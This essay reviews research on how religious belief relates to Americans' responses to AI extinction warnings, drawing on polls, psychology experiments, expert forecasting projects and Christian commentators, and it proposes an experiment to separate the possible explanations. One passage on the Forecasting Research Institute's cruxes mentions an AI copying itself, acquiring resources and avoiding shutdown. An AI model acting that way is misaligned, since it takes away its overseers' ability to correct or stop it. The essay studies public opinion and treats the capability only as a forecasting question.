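In June 2026, 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Concern rose from 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% by early August 2023, and has hardly changed since. Americans did not become much less religious in those eight months, so a decline in faith can't explain the jump. But people can be concerned about AI in daily life without thinking about extinction. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

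Pew's published totals combine all adults, regardless of religion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, breaks its answers down by party, age and use of AI, but not by religion. Its tables therefore don't show whether churchgoers and atheists answered differently.

*Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Christian pollster Lifeway Research, reports a September 2025 online survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on their religion. The share was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among those without. The margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each group, but the 12-point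 gap is probably too big to be chance.

Barna, another Christian polling firm, reports that 83% of practising Christians worry about AI misinterpreting scripture, compared with 74% of all adults. The gap between practising Christians and other adults must be somewhat wider than nine points, because the 74% figure includes both groups. Barna also found that 65% of practising Christians, and about four in five pastors, were concerned about AI starting to act as a replacement for God.

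All these questions concern harm to the faith, and devout people have more to lose if a chatbot misreads the Bible. An atheist who expects AI to kill everyone could answer that none of this worries them. Lifeway also surveyed only churchgoers, so its figures can't show how they compare with other Americans.

Studies of general attitudes to AI disagree about whether religious people view it more or less favourably. *God or the machine* (2026) linked stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes. Its second study, of 411 religious Americans, examined possible reasons, including an aversion to "playing God" and a belief that God created people in his own image. Barna found that practising Christians trusted AI more than pastors or non-practising Christians did, according to Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth*. *How sociodemographic factors relate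 to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, also associates religiosity with greater trust.

Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, suggest that faith might make people more open to a machine's moral advice because religions encourage humility and a habit of seeking wisdom, and accustom people to the idea of nonhuman minds. This is compatible with the hostility that other researchers found, since someone could ask a chatbot about forgiveness and still think its makers presumptuous. We can't infer from either attitude how that person would judge a warning of a 10% chance of extinction.

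AI may also affect religion. In one experiment from *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered people's religious conviction, at least temporarily. If a poll finds that people who follow AI news closely are less religious, the news may be part of the reason.

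### Gods and machines in the laboratory

Lonsdale says that atheists alarmed about AI have made themselves a God, but people with no stake in the argument may also connect AI with God. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked 76 psychology students at a French university how they felt about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. Questions included whether the students could trust each one to protect them and whether they could see it as bad. Their attitudes to AI and robots were very similar, and were closer to their attitudes to gods than to their attitudes to humans or animals.

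The resemblance was mostly in the negative feelings. Students who could feel anger or disappointment towards gods tended to feel the same towards the machines. Negative feelings towards gods accounted for about 43% of the variation in negative feelings towards the machines, compared with only 7% for positive feelings. The questions came from a scale that psychologists had designed to measure attitudes to God, so a different questionnaire might have put AI closer to, say, governments or large companies.

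A second experiment tested whether people made the association before they had time to think. For a quarter of a second, forty-nine people saw either a word for gods, artificial beings or natural beings, or a neutral phrase. They then had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. They recognised religious words such as "sanctuary" 59 milliseconds faster than ordinary words after seeing a word for gods, and also after seeing a word for AI or robots. The advantage was eight milliseconds after a word for humans or animals and two after the neutral phrase.

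Spatola and Urbanska offer an explanation that has little to do with religion, which is that people may sort things into "like me" and "not like me" and put both gods and computers in the second group. Even if the link is specifically religious, it appeared in ordinary French people with little knowledge of AI, so it can't be unique to rationalists. The experiments also didn't include a warning, so they can't show whether the link makes warnings more or less believable.

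In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. Thinking about God made people more willing to consider a computer's recommendations on matters from films to dental procedures. Their explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that human advisers make mistakes. They also found a matching pattern in data on automated financial advice from 53,563 people in 21 countries.

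*Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five experiments that had been run online. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as a failure. The effect was indistinguishable from zero, with correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 in the first four experiments. At a correlation of 0.03, thinking about God accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

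Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggested that the results may have depended on how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. The 21-country comparison remains, but religious countries also differ from secular ones in wealth, banking and other ways, so religion may not explain its result. The evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on the claim that mentioning God makes an audience trust machines.

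### People who expect the end of the world

Beliefs about the end of the world are more clearly connected with how people respond to danger. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop the questionnaire used in *End of world beliefs are common*. Respondents say how soon they think the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much control they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

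The main study surveyed 1,409 Americans: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to consider one of five kinds of global risk, including technological ones such as unregulated AI (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Participants rated how severe the risk was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

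People who thought the end was near rated such risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme measures, though one might expect them to be indifferent. Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime fear risks such as climate change, pandemics and AI more than others do. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously. Those who thought God would cause it gave less support to extreme measures.

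A person's religion is a poor guide to how they will respond to AI warnings. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to say that God would end the world, and people who said this were less supportive of drastic action. But these two groups also tended to see the end as a good thing, and people who saw it that way were more supportive of drastic action. This result puzzled the researchers. Religious groups also felt the end was closer than non-religious people did, and people who felt it was closer were more alarmed.

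These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. Political orientation explained less than 6% of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, according to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, so the questionnaire measures more than party preference.

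The survey provides less evidence about AI in particular. With five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have considered technology, or fewer than 50 from each religious group on average. The survey also can't show that the beliefs caused the responses, because an anxious person might both expect the world to end soon and see danger everywhere. And someone could oppose martial law without dismissing the warning. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* quotes Billet's advice that anyone who wants agreement on AI safety should learn how different communities interpret the threat. That is sensible, but he hasn't yet tested which interpretations matter most for AI.

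### Experts who barely moved

Perhaps people with more knowledge and more time would be less influenced by their general outlook. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

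The two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A leading candidate was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the groups' gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project.

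This is partly because raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence roughly 200 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. Few arguments are that strong, and a sceptic who already knew the main ones would have little reason to change their estimate much.

Ethical Psychology, a blog that summarised the press coverage, attributes the remaining gap to different expectations about AI's long-term development and to "fundamental worldview disparities". Worldview here includes beliefs about how often the world changes drastically and how far to trust a long theoretical argument. People can disagree about these without mentioning God, although Carlsmith's essays on deep atheism suggest that attitudes to the universe might explain some of the differences.

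The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The project had only 22 participants, who met within weeks of GPT-4's release, so it can't show how experts in general would respond to the AI of 2026.

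*Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers far more people. Its three authors used language models to identify the premises in what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They sorted each premise into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they differed.

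On extinction, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

The speakers had two or three hours to explain themselves, and only one compared AI warnings to a religion, as Andreessen and Lonsdale have done in public. Other attempts to explain the fear away were also rare. Two speakers attributed it to a century of robot stories, and one to clever men's anxiety about losing status. Ten speakers argued instead that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

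The study examined only the reasons podcast guests expressed, and guests may keep religious motives to themselves. The models inferred many premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of the premises about values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests that the extraction was reliable but doesn't show whether the guests were candid.

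### Peter Thiel and the clergy

Christians have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from the same scriptures. In September and October 2025 the investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. According to recordings the *Washington Post* obtained, he said this century's Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type. Thiel was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

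Thiel's argument draws on Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that destruction will come suddenly while people talk of peace and safety. Thiel reasons that a tyrant could win power over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising to prevent it. On this view, someone who calls for a global halt to AI is preparing the way for a danger worse than AI.

That same October, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing so. In May 2025, two evangelical pastors who had advised President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had written to him that they wanted America to lead in useful AI, but they warned against building machines smarter than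 people that nobody knew how to control. Some conservative Christian media also pass on such warnings. The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) opens with chief executives' fear that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

Thiel and the clergy disagree about whether an uncontrolled machine is more dangerous than a government strong enough to stop people from building one. That is a reasonable question even for people who don't believe in the Antichrist. A worldwide ban would probably require inspectors to track advanced chips in every major country, and an atheist who fears state power could object to that as strongly as Thiel does. A handful of prominent men can't show how most Christians respond, but their disagreement does show that Christian faith alone doesn't determine which danger a person fears more.

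### Three explanations for a gap

If a good poll did find that churchgoers take warnings of extinction less seriously than atheists do, one possible explanation would be their metaphysical beliefs. They might believe that God would prevent extinction, or that a machine without a soul could never outwit people. Billet's finding about people who expect God to end the world is the best evidence that such beliefs matter, although it concerns support for extreme measures against many kinds of risk.

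Churchgoers might also have no objection to the forecast but distrust the people making it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), researchers concerned with AI's present harms complain that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and some call the alignment researchers' concerns pseudo-religious. These critics work on AI themselves, so distrust of the messenger doesn't depend on going to church. But a churchgoer who has read what Yudkowsky writes about religious believers has an extra reason to wonder whether he would take their interests seriously.

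Political identity could produce the same gap. White evangelicals vote overwhelmingly Republican, and a Republican president has called the danger a hoax. In a simple poll, an evangelical who follows the president's lead on AI would look like someone whose faith had made them sceptical. Bristow and colleagues warn about this kind of sorting, in which people's opinions on a new subject line up with camps they already belong to. It leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support carries weight because nobody expected it from their side. Moore and Rodriguez could be such validators for evangelicals, as long as their listeners don't come to see AI safety as the other party's cause.

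Current data can't separate these explanations. Billet's team accounted for conservatism but did not vary who delivered the warning. *God or the machine* suggests that social identity may help explain religious people's hostility to AI, but social identity could include both distrust and politics.

### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers can't randomly assign people a religion, but they can vary a warning so that each explanation predicts a different result. A few weeks before the experiment, they would ask participants about their religion, their political party and whether they believe God would ever allow humanity to die out. The delay matters because people who have just answered a question about God may read the warning differently.

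Each participant would then read a one-page warning from an AI researcher. The researcher's qualifications and technical argument would always be the same, but a computer would choose four other details at random, making 16 possible versions. The researcher would be either a regular churchgoer or an atheist. Either a Republican or a Democratic senator would sponsor the law the researcher recommends. The predicted disaster would kill either everyone or nine people in ten. The wording would be either plain or religious, with terms such as "godlike" and "apocalypse". Participants would then estimate the chance of the disaster and say whether they supported the law.

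The contrast between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills nine in ten people is meant to isolate the effect of belief in divine protection. Someone who trusts God's promise to Noah has a reason to rule out extinction, but the promise doesn't rule out a disaster that leaves survivors.

| Explanation | Detail that should matter | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical belief | Whether anyone survives | People who expect God's protection doubt total extinction much more than the lesser disaster, and other people don't |
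| Trust in the messenger | The researcher's religion | Religious listeners give a higher estimate when the researcher goes to church, whichever party sponsors the law |
| Political identity | The senator's party | Listeners back the law when their own party sponsors it, whether or not they are religious |

The experiment would need to be large. If opinion on the law is evenly divided, about 3,100 people are enough to detect reliably that one detail changes support by five percentage points. Detecting that the change is five points bigger among religious people than among others would take four times as many people, about 12,500, because the comparison involves four groups instead of two, each half the size. It would take even more if few participants expect God's protection.

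More than one explanation could be true. A churchgoing researcher might also persuade religious listeners because they assume that someone who shares their view of God has already taken that view into account, which would make the effects of trust and metaphysics harder to separate. Asking participants afterwards why they believed or doubted the researcher would help a little, though people often don't know their own reasons.

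### Whether to use religious language

None of these experiments compared a warning in religious language with the same warning in plain words, so there is no good evidence on whether calling superintelligence a god or an apocalypse helps or does harm. Spatola and Urbanska's results suggest that some listeners will think of gods even if the speaker doesn't mention them. The failed replication gives no reason to expect that mentioning God will make an audience more receptive to anything about AI.

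In Billet's survey, people who thought humans would end the world took the risks more seriously, while those who thought God would end it were less willing to support drastic prevention. This tentatively suggests that a speaker who wants a law might do better to stress that companies are choosing to build these machines and could choose not to. Talk of an apocalypse could make some listeners think of an event that no legislature can prevent. But this is a guess from correlations, and the respondents who expected the end soonest were also among the most eager to act. Someone invited to speak at a church could learn more by asking the pastor beforehand how the congregation would react to the word "apocalypse."
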